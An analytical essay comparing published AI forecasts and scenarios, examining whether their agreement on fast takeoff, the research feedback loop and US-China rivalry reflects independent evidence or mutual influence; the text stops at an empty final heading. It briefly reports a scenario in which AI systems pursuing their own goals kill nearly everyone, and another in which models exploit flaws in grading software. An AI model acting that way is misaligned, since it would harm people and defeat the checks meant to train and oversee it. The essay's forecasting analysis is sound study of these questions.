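# Why AI forecasts agree about takeoff and geopolitics, and how far forecasters influence one another

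## The published outlooks and the reasons they might agree

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and what will happen to the world once it does. Since 2024, a few long documents on the subject have reached readers far outside the field, and many of their authors tell overlapping stories. In these stories, AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, its abilities then rise very fast, the United States and China race for the lead, and biological weapons become easier to make. Readers will probably believe this more after meeting it three times than after meeting it once. Whether they should depends on how the authors came to agree. The later accounts add a lot of support if each author looked at different evidence, but the third adds almost none if its author got the story from the other two.

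Published accounts of AI's future, or outlooks, include forecasts, scenarios and proposals. A forecast attaches a probability or a range of dates to a claim about the future. A scenario is a concrete story of one possible future, and its authors need not think every detail is likely. A proposal describes a future that its authors want.

### Timelines, takeoff and the research feedback loop

Most outlooks focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do the mental work people do about as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at all such work. A forecaster's timeline is an estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months to a few years. Timelines and takeoff length are separate estimates, though people often confuse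 them. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2030 followed by thirty years of gradual improvement, while another expects no AGI until 2050 but superintelligence within about a year after that.

In the faster stories, the research feedback loop connects them. AI companies improve their models through research. People think up a change to the design or the training, write the code, run experiments on expensive chips and keep what works. AI can do some of this. Suppose it makes research go 1.5 times as fast. A year's progress then takes eight months, and the new AI is a better researcher than the old one, so the next year's worth of progress takes less than eight. Whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and on how much of the work has to wait for chips, data or the outside world.

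### Five outlooks

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a series of essays published that June. The forecast extends trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each growing roughly threefold a year, and adds further gains from turning chatbots into agents. Aschenbrenner argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The series also urges action, with chapters on locking down the AI companies' secrets and staying ahead of China.

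The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates coding in early 2027. China steals the company's model, and superintelligence arrives within about a year. In one ending, the race continues and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control. The team, now the nonprofit AI Futures Project, published numerical forecasts alongside the story and said its goal was predictive accuracy, not advocacy.

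Less than two weeks later, by coincidence, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform economies over decades because organizations are slow to change how they work. They meant to describe the median outcome but put no probabilities on it. By their own account, the essay is also a prescription for how to treat the technology.

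The other two outlooks present scenarios rather than predictions. In *Advanced AI*, published in July 2025, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios run from a plateau to a takeoff, with two endings each, and policymakers are meant to test their plans against the whole set. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has the same form and purpose. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a plan for slowing AI development, as the news site Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The team introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. Even under this plan, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author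 returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it. It built the set from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether there is a treaty, and then discarded most of the 512 possible combinations. It dropped some because they were inconsistent, but it also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre says it did this for relevance to policy, "not because it is unlikely". The number of the ten endings in which something happens therefore doesn't show how likely the Centre thinks it is.

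A scenario written for accuracy has a milder version of the same problem. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big points, such as how much the government gets involved, and then had to fill in details it knew to be improbable. Lifland recalled odds of perhaps 10 or 20 percent for the particular goals that the AI systems end up with. Always choosing the most likely next step also makes a scenario too uneventful. If some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 percent. A good scenario therefore needs some unlikely events, and two scenarios that share one of them may have very little else in common.

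### Three things people call agreement

Two outlooks can include the same event, give it a similar probability, and offer the same causal explanation for it. They can easily include the same event without agreeing on either its probability or its causes.

The clearest case is the two rival teams of April 2025. That July, some of their members attended a workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk. One statement they all endorsed was that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029.

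The two teams disagreed widely despite both accepting that sentence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with it "only barely", since their median dates were then 2030, 2033 and 2035. They thought that progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research, which had not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon. They thought that nobody could build it inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which could not be rushed. Both teams also thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. But Narayanan and Kapoor thought high scores were weak evidence that AI could do the job, and they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

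Whether the forecasts still agree after news arrives depends on the causal account behind each one. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because their slow forecast rests on how people adopt AI rather than how capable it becomes. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The forecast from Kokotajlo's team depends almost entirely on how good AI is at research, so one impressive model could move that team's dates by years and leave Narayanan and Kapoor's unchanged.

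### Why the same date can mean different things

Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are only using different definitions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, lists eight definitions in use. Some concern what a system can do, others its effect on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because a capability can exist for years before firms reorganize around it. Wording alone can also create an apparent disagreement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

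It also produces false agreement, which is harder to notice because nobody argues about it. Two people can both predict "AGI by 2030" and mean different things. One may be using the definition in OpenAI's charter, where AGI does most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The other may be using the one in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so is making a much bolder claim. "Automated AI research" has the same problem. The Centre for Future Generations counts it as achieved once AI can speed up the whole research process threefold, whereas in *AI 2027* AI goes on to take over the research entirely.

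Not all disagreement disappears this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organization with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Even with the definition fixed, a forecaster can truthfully give more than one date for AGI. One is the mode, which is the most likely year. Another is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47 percent thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total probability first passes 50 percent. Forecasts of AGI nearly always have this lopsided shape, because the technology cannot arrive in the past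 and might take a very long time.

The title of *AI 2027*, for example, is close to its authors' most likely year. Their medians on publication day were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began, and when it moved later the team kept the story's dates, partly because changing them would have taken so much work. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new median-based estimates and reported a large shift, which the team complained about in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Measuring from 2027 instead of from the original medians makes Kokotajlo's forecast appear to have shifted one year more than it did, and Lifland's four years more.

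The most famous coincidence in this literature is that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo et al. both picked 2027 for the same event, but the shared date doesn't show how closely their odds matched. Aschenbrenner called the date "strikingly plausible," a phrase that doesn't specify a probability. Kokotajlo et al. gave it as their most likely year, which can differ from the median.

### Where agreement can come from

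If two forecasters do agree, in both probability and reasons, the best explanation would be that they looked at different evidence and it pointed the same way. Sarma and colleagues take roughly this view of the general drift toward earlier dates. They think the signal is stronger because expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power, which they call "independent methods", had all moved earlier. That is true if the methods are independent, but the researchers who answer surveys, the traders and the modelers all watch the same few companies release the same few products.

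That would make it shared evidence, where several people judge the same facts independently. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which AI competes with human experts, is a small example. Lifland moved to an earlier median in December 2024 partly because AI scored higher on it than expected. The Centre for Future Generations used the same benchmark for its figures on how far AI automates research in each scenario. Neither was wrong to use it, but if the seven tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real research, both will have erred in the same direction for the same reason.

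Influence is a change in one forecaster's view that comes from another forecaster's view, apart from any new facts. People rarely admit to it, but Lifland did when explaining an earlier revision. Between January and mid-2024, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035, which Lifland attributed at least in part to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Forecasters can also adopt each other's numbers. The Centre's takeoff scenario has a RE-Bench score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, exactly the median prediction at the time on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which the Centre had used as a baseline. Counting the two figures as separate forecasts would therefore count the Metaculus prediction twice.

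Forecasters may also start from the same assumptions, which, unlike shared evidence, may have no observation behind them. When the Centre's authors narrowed down their 512 combinations, they discarded as unrealistic any that had an arms race between the United States and China but no automation of AI research. They reasoned that AI would not become a top national security priority without that automation. That decision is why the race and the feedback loop occur together in their scenarios. Aschenbrenner also links the two, on the similar premise that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. The premise may well be right, but its use in both forecasts does not test it.

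Selection, unlike the causes above, can make published forecasts agree without contact between forecasters or a common source. People who expect fast and drastic change have a reason to spend a year writing about it, while those who expect 2035 to look much like today have less to write, and some refuse on principle to write scenarios. When members of the *AI 2027* team pressed them for a concrete picture of 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter that scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". Detailed AI scenarios will therefore lean toward takeoff even if most experts do not. Readers also select among the scenarios. Lifland remarked that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to finish, and a story in which the world is transformed has an advantage over one in which firms slowly update their software.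 Surveys have a similar problem, since researchers who are hopeful about AI may be more likely to enter the field and to respond. In 2021 Lifland, whose own median was then 2060, discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety on the grounds that the field selects for short timelines.

Several of these causes can affect the same person in the same year. In January 2024, when work began on the first draft of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. By publication fifteen months later, their medians were 2028 and 2031, and the gap had shrunk from eleven years to three. The team has published reasons for most of these changes. Lifland moved his median earlier, first because of the people around him, then because of RE-Bench and the early output of a model the team was building. Kokotajlo moved his median later in February 2025. He credited an argument that Lifland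 and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing, but added that it had probably persuaded him only because of events such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

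## Where outlooks agree and part on the research feedback loop and fast takeoff

The fast-takeoff scenario consists of four claims. First, AI takes over the coding in AI research and then the rest of the research. Second, AI progress speeds up as a result. Third, the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited supply of computing power. Fourth, a fast takeoff follows. Each claim assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. A reader who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only 41 percent.

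Three of the outlooks put numbers on these claims. Aschenbrenner gives his in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second essay of Situational Awareness. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the numbers behind *AI 2027* in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. Özcan and colleagues give theirs in "Take-off", the fastest of the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations.

| | Situational Awareness | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Özcan and colleagues |
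|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over coding | No separate date | March 2027 | From February 2026 |
| AI takes over research | End of 2027, or 2028 | August 2027 | Mid-2028, almost entirely |
| Research speed-up | 10 times | 5 times with AI coders, 25 with AI researchers, 2,000 with superintelligence | 1.5 times in 2026, 3 times in 2027 |
| Computing power | Scarce, but AI uses it at least 10 times as well | No growth in training compute | Training compute grows more than fivefold a year |
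| Superintelligence | Perhaps less than a year after AGI | December 2027 | January 2029 |

The dates in the middle column come from the *AI 2027* story, but the forecast behind it was much less definite. Assuming AI took over coding in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for superintelligence at April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to after 2100.

### From coding to research

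Kokotajlo and Lifland split AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expect AI to learn to carry out experiments first, because code is plentiful to train on and easy to check. By their definition, a company has a "superhuman coder" when it can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including judging what is worth trying, a skill known as research taste.

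Aschenbrenner thinks this skill is less mysterious than it sounds. Some of the biggest advances of the past decade were tiny changes to a network's arithmetic, and one came from fixing a bug. In the "Take-off" scenario, companies train agents on complete logs of past research until the agents can predict how experiments will turn out.

The outlooks differ more on how long AI needs to get from coding to research. Özcan and colleagues allow about two and a half years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was about four months, with a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. They published their estimate alongside one of nearly seven months from four forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

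Observers disagree even about how far AI has already come. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR estimated that AI was developing about twice as fast at Anthropic as in earlier years, mostly because of AI's own help, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Progress is often measured by the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's measurements on its own work show that this length, at 80 percent reliability, grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Both findings can be true, since AI that reliably handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time,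 though it would be far from able to run the research itself.

### How much faster research gets

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Their superhuman coder writes code about 100 times as fast as people do, but they put the multiplier at only 5 because researchers still have to decide what to do next and wait for experiments to run. Even 5 is hard to reach if nothing else about the work changes, since coding would have to take up about 80 percent of the time in every project. Lifland answers that a company with almost unlimited labor can switch to research that needs less computing power. Both say they don't know the true figure and that 5 is their best guess.

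Özcan and colleagues are more cautious. In their scenario, AI teams have doubled the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast, because companies can't run enough experiments at once.

Similar speed-ups can also rest on different assumptions about how much extra researchers speed up progress. Aschenbrenner imagines about 100 million automated researchers where a leading company now has a few hundred people. Allowing for their greater speed, he puts this at a million times the research effort and expects progress to become ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 25-fold speed-up from AI researchers who are 30 times as numerous as the human staff and 30 times as fast, which is about 900 times the effort. If research speed rises with a fixed power of effort, doubling the effort would make research 12 percent faster on Aschenbrenner's numbers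 and 39 percent faster on theirs. Aschenbrenner calls the tenfold figure conservative, so the real gap between them may be smaller.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's later steps depend on much larger multipliers. They estimated that human researchers working without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one that is vastly better than any human, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the 80 percent range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million. If the speed of research climbs from 25 to 250 times the human rate, 19 years of work takes about four months. The forecast of a fast takeoff therefore assumes that the remaining problems are hard and that AI will work on them hundreds of times as fast as people could.

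### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Better AI makes research faster, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, weighs these effects using economists' standard method.

Let A stand for the efficiency of a company's AI software, meaning how much AI labor it gets from a given amount of computing power. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, two numbers govern how fast A grows. The first, λ (lambda), measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The other, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's model the researchers are people. Once AI does the research, the size of the workforce is the computing power multiplied by A, so better software also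 means more researchers. With computing power constant, the equation becomes

rate of growth of A = k × Aʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β

and k is a constant. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, doubling again and again in the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The loop therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

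Suppose λ is 0.7, so doubling the number of AI researchers makes research 62 percent faster. Suppose also that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If β is 0.2, each doubling makes further progress 13 percent slower for the same effort, and the extra researchers more than make up for it. The second doubling takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take 3.3 years. If β is instead 1.2, each doubling makes further progress 56 percent slower for the same effort, which is more than the extra researchers can offset. The second doubling takes 17 months, and all ten take 75 years.

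AI does all the research in both cases. A company could automate its research completely and still see the feedback loop fade. More chips would help because they add researchers without using up any ideas, which is one reason the fivefold yearly growth in the "Take-off" scenario matters.

The accelerating case can't continue forever either. Its tenth doubling takes 16 days, and in the equation A reaches infinity before the end of the fourth year. Ord points out that this could only happen if the time to go around the loop, from one AI system to the next, shrank toward zero. If training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, say, progress may still be extremely fast, but the curve never becomes vertical. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end around when companies can't shorten that cycle any further.

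### From Good's argument to the AI Futures Model

The idea of the loop goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than any person at all intellectual work could therefore design a still better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner's essay opens with this passage. Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement but not at any particular speed, so it fits the 75-year case above as well as the 3.3-year one.

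Later authors tried to estimate the speed. Ord traces equations of this kind to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The best-known recent version is the Full Takeoff Model, which the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how it works. Davidson started from an estimate of the computing power needed to train human-level AI, based on comparisons with the human brain. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as training runs grow. He also had to estimate how much more training it takes to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them. Automated labor and experiments then improve the software, though ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model. Better software lets each chip do more, which automates more tasks.

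With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project released a model in December 2025. It uses METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, instead of a comparison with the brain, and extrapolates them to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding. The model then tracks improvements in AI's research taste. Once AI does all the research, the fastest takeoffs happen when taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, so that each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last.

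The team's view on this point changed a lot. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, much as in the accelerating example above. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if taste is the only thing improving. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and in only 17 percent do they shorten at least as fast as in the original model. Takeoff in the new model is faster than those figures suggest, because it also includes growth in computing power. Even so, Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave only a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of full coding automation, and 60 percent that it would arrive within three.

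The new model also put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The team attributed the change more to improvements in the model than to new evidence. The old timelines model had not properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and it had ignored the computing power needed for experiments. Critics had always stressed that these two factors slow progress. The team has since moved its dates earlier again, as the blogger Zvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026.

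Davidson's model and both of the team's models share several assumptions. All three use a fixed formula to calculate software progress from research labor, and Davidson's model and the team's new one also include computing power for experiments. All three combine many different abilities into a single scale or a short series of milestones. They also leave out most of the outside world. The AI Futures Model, for instance, does not model training data separately and in effect assumes that the supply of good data improves as fast as the algorithms do. It converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, although the claim about superintelligence depends on that conversion.

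Ord adds that equations like the one above measure efficiency rather than intelligence, because they describe a growing number of equally able AI researchers. AI could also work on becoming smarter, so leaving this out could make the predictions too cautious, and it means that nobody has yet modeled what Good described. Ord also shows that the results depend partly on the usual choice of Aʳ, which makes any growth faster than exponential end in a vertical curve, while other equally reasonable equations do not.

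Similar answers from several models are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem. Kokotajlo made a related point in December 2025, writing that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about which numbers to use.

### Computing power and data

Aschenbrenner regarded limited computing power as the most important obstacle to the feedback loop. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few hundred people use now, and they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if more research effort speeds up progress so much, tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. One obvious answer is that the academics don't have the chips those companies have.

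In reply, Aschenbrenner listed ways to get more out of each chip. Researchers can test many ideas at small scale, and the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained the original on eight chips in a few days. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. AI that had learned from every past experiment could also guess the results of many new ones without running them.

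These replies make a tenfold speed-up believable, but most of them describe savings that a company can make only once. After AI has stopped writing buggy experiments, for example, there are no further savings from avoiding bugs. The exception is better algorithms, which let the same chips run more experiments, and those lead to still better algorithms. Whether this continues for long depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and so again on λ and β. Aschenbrenner read the evidence as favoring acceleration. He added that even if it doesn't, the jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would probably overcome diminishing returns for a good while.

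METR's evaluators at Anthropic reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks, as Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is transforming research. In the newsletter's *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

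A lack of suitable training data could also stop the loop. AI learns quickly in subjects where a computer can mark its answers, such as mathematics and much of coding, but most other subjects have no automatic marker. In "The Plateau", the slowest scenario by Özcan and colleagues, companies have AI agents write the marking software, but each subject needs its own, and the models learn to exploit its flaws instead of learning the task. Progress has slowed by late 2026, and in one ending, a training run with five times as much computing power as any before it brings only modest gains. They also wrote "Take-off", in which models grade one another's work well enough to learn even from subjects without clear answers. The two scenarios differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI can learn such subjects, which nobody could check in 2025.

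### The need for feedback from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more basic, because it would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast. Their original essay compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data, but that loop has taken more than two decades because mistakes on the road kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the knowledge that gives people power over the world to be similarly slow to acquire. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on real people, and societies will not and should not let AI companies do this as fast as they like.

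The two authors later restated in AI as Normal Technology that the limits on powerful AI are mostly outside the AI, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also doubt that more research means more progress. The volume of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, yet researchers kept working on the same few ideas, and the field had neglected neural networks for decades before they succeeded. If AIs doing research behaved the same way, 100 million of them might explore very few new directions.

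The main reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. He argued that self-driving cars have needed decades because current AI needs so much data to learn anything, and that AI research could reduce that need. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the delay can't reflect a law about driving. ChatGPT also already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from. Alexander denied that a fast takeoff requires a sudden break, since the growth would be continuous but very steep. He also argued that the slow spread of AI through hospitals and courts would not delay the research feedback loop, which runs inside companies that adopt their own models at once.

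The driving example is a good reply for driving, but it works less well for drug trials, where most of the delay comes from waiting to see what happens to the patients. A smarter researcher might need fewer trials, but each would still take years if the disease develops over years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for AI research, because AI experiments run on computers and harm nobody if they fail. They concede that unlimited speed-ups in AI methods are possible, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. Their objection therefore applies mostly to the last link of the chain. AI companies could end up with systems that are superhuman at AI research, and perhaps at anything else a computer can simulate or score, while medicine and politics continue at close to their old pace. That might count as superintelligence, depending partly on the definition, but it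 would not be the world *AI 2027* describes.

### What other AI researchers think

All of these authors have thought about takeoff for years, and most know one another's work. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a much wider group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the fall of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues responded, 15 percent of those contacted. The survey is now three years old and was taken soon after GPT-4's release, but it predates both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, so neither can have influenced the answers.

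About 300 of the respondents read a short version of the feedback argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct. Others considered the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate was a 20 percent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Their median estimates for AI vastly better than humans were 10 and 60 percent over the same periods.

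The typical researcher thus thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong, and the fast version unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was one year, counted from an earlier starting point. The researchers' answers had hardly changed since 2016, even though their median date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The news that led them to expect such AI sooner apparently did not change what they expected to follow.

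Another question in the survey bears on the dispute over computing power. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computing had fallen less, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. If they were right, adding many automated researchers would speed up progress less than the outlooks suppose. But the evidence is weak, because so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misread the question.

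A smaller and more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026), gives the reasons behind such views. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen interviewees described the same path as the outlooks, from coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

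They agreed much less about what comes afterward. In sixteen of the interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, often expecting ideas to be harder for AI, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, people at the companies said they had watched one supposed limit after another disappear, and academics said companies have investors to impress. Some also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce the same split even if nobody changed their mind.

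The sample overstates how much researchers in general worry about the loop. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as self-improving AI, and another ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They asked for people who disagreed, but someone who had never thought about the subject was unlikely to be included. One academic told them that most AI researchers don't think about it at all.

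The interviews also suggest that the story is less popular outside the United States. A professor from China said that people there don't consider an intelligence explosion possible, or think it is years away, and that Chinese companies care about applications that make money. Participants described similar skepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative because they rest on a handful of people. But in the larger survey, respondents who had gone to college in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

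## Where outlooks agree and part on international competition

If AI speeds up its own development, a country that starts six months ahead could soon have AI that its rival would otherwise need years to build. Most of the geopolitics in the outlooks follows from this possibility. The outlooks broadly agree on five claims: the United States and China are the two contenders, computing power decides which of them leads, China steals American models or methods, governments draw close to the leading companies, and racing cuts the time spent on safety.

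Aschenbrenner makes most of these claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of *AI 2040*, explains its plan in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. Of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, "Arms Race" and "Take-off" come closest to the American stories.

| | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | AI 2040 | "Arms Race" and "Take-off" |
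|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contenders | China and an American-led alliance | The United States and China | The United States and China, as partners in a deal | The United States and China, with Europe caught between them |
| Computing power | China could outbuild the United States | China has 10 percent of the world's supply | Each country audits the other's chips | Chip shortages hold China back |
| Theft | Likely unless companies improve security | China steals a leading model in February 2027 | Secure data centers make copying a model very slow | China steals several models in early 2027 ("Arms Race") |
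| Governments and companies | A government project by about 2028 | A military contract, then tighter control | Licensed chips and inspected data centers | A secret joint project, or support for private champions |
| Safety | A long lead buys time for it | A short lead discourages caution | Both countries slow down together | Speed comes first |

### Chips and stolen models

Kokotajlo's team and Aschenbrenner both think computing power is decisive, but they draw opposite conclusions about China. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese factories also seemed able to make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though in unknown quantities. Huawei's version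 was only two to three times worse in performance per dollar.

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China is stuck at about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, while American companies together have 70 percent. China stays behind if chips are the main limit, but may win if electricity is. Forecasters can therefore agree that "compute decides" and still disagree about who will lead. The AI company Anthropic, which published two scenarios for 2028, considers chips the main limit. It credits American export controls with holding China back, though it also competes with the Chinese companies those controls restrict.

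The forecasts also differ on how much a theft would achieve. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing an automated AI researcher could put China ahead, because China could start its own feedback loop and run it less cautiously. In *AI 2027*, the theft helps much less. Six months later, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind, and its AI speeds up research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips. In "Arms Race", China catches up completely by June 2027 but then falls behind again because it lacks infrastructure and practical know-how.

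*AI 2027* and "Arms Race", which came out three months later, share more than the theft. In both, China gathers its researchers in a special zone beside a giant power plant, and Chinese spies hold off stealing a model because they expect to get only one chance and want a better model. The number 200 also appears in both. In *AI 2027*, 200 company researchers and 50 officials know about the most advanced model, and in "Arms Race" 200 employees and officials know about the secret American project.

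Two teams could easily have predicted a theft independently, since weak security at AI companies was public knowledge. They are much less likely to have invented the same incidental details, so the European team probably borrowed some of them. The theft also appears in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, but that scenario reuses the companies and models of *AI 2027* and shouldn't count as another forecast.

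### Governments, companies and safety

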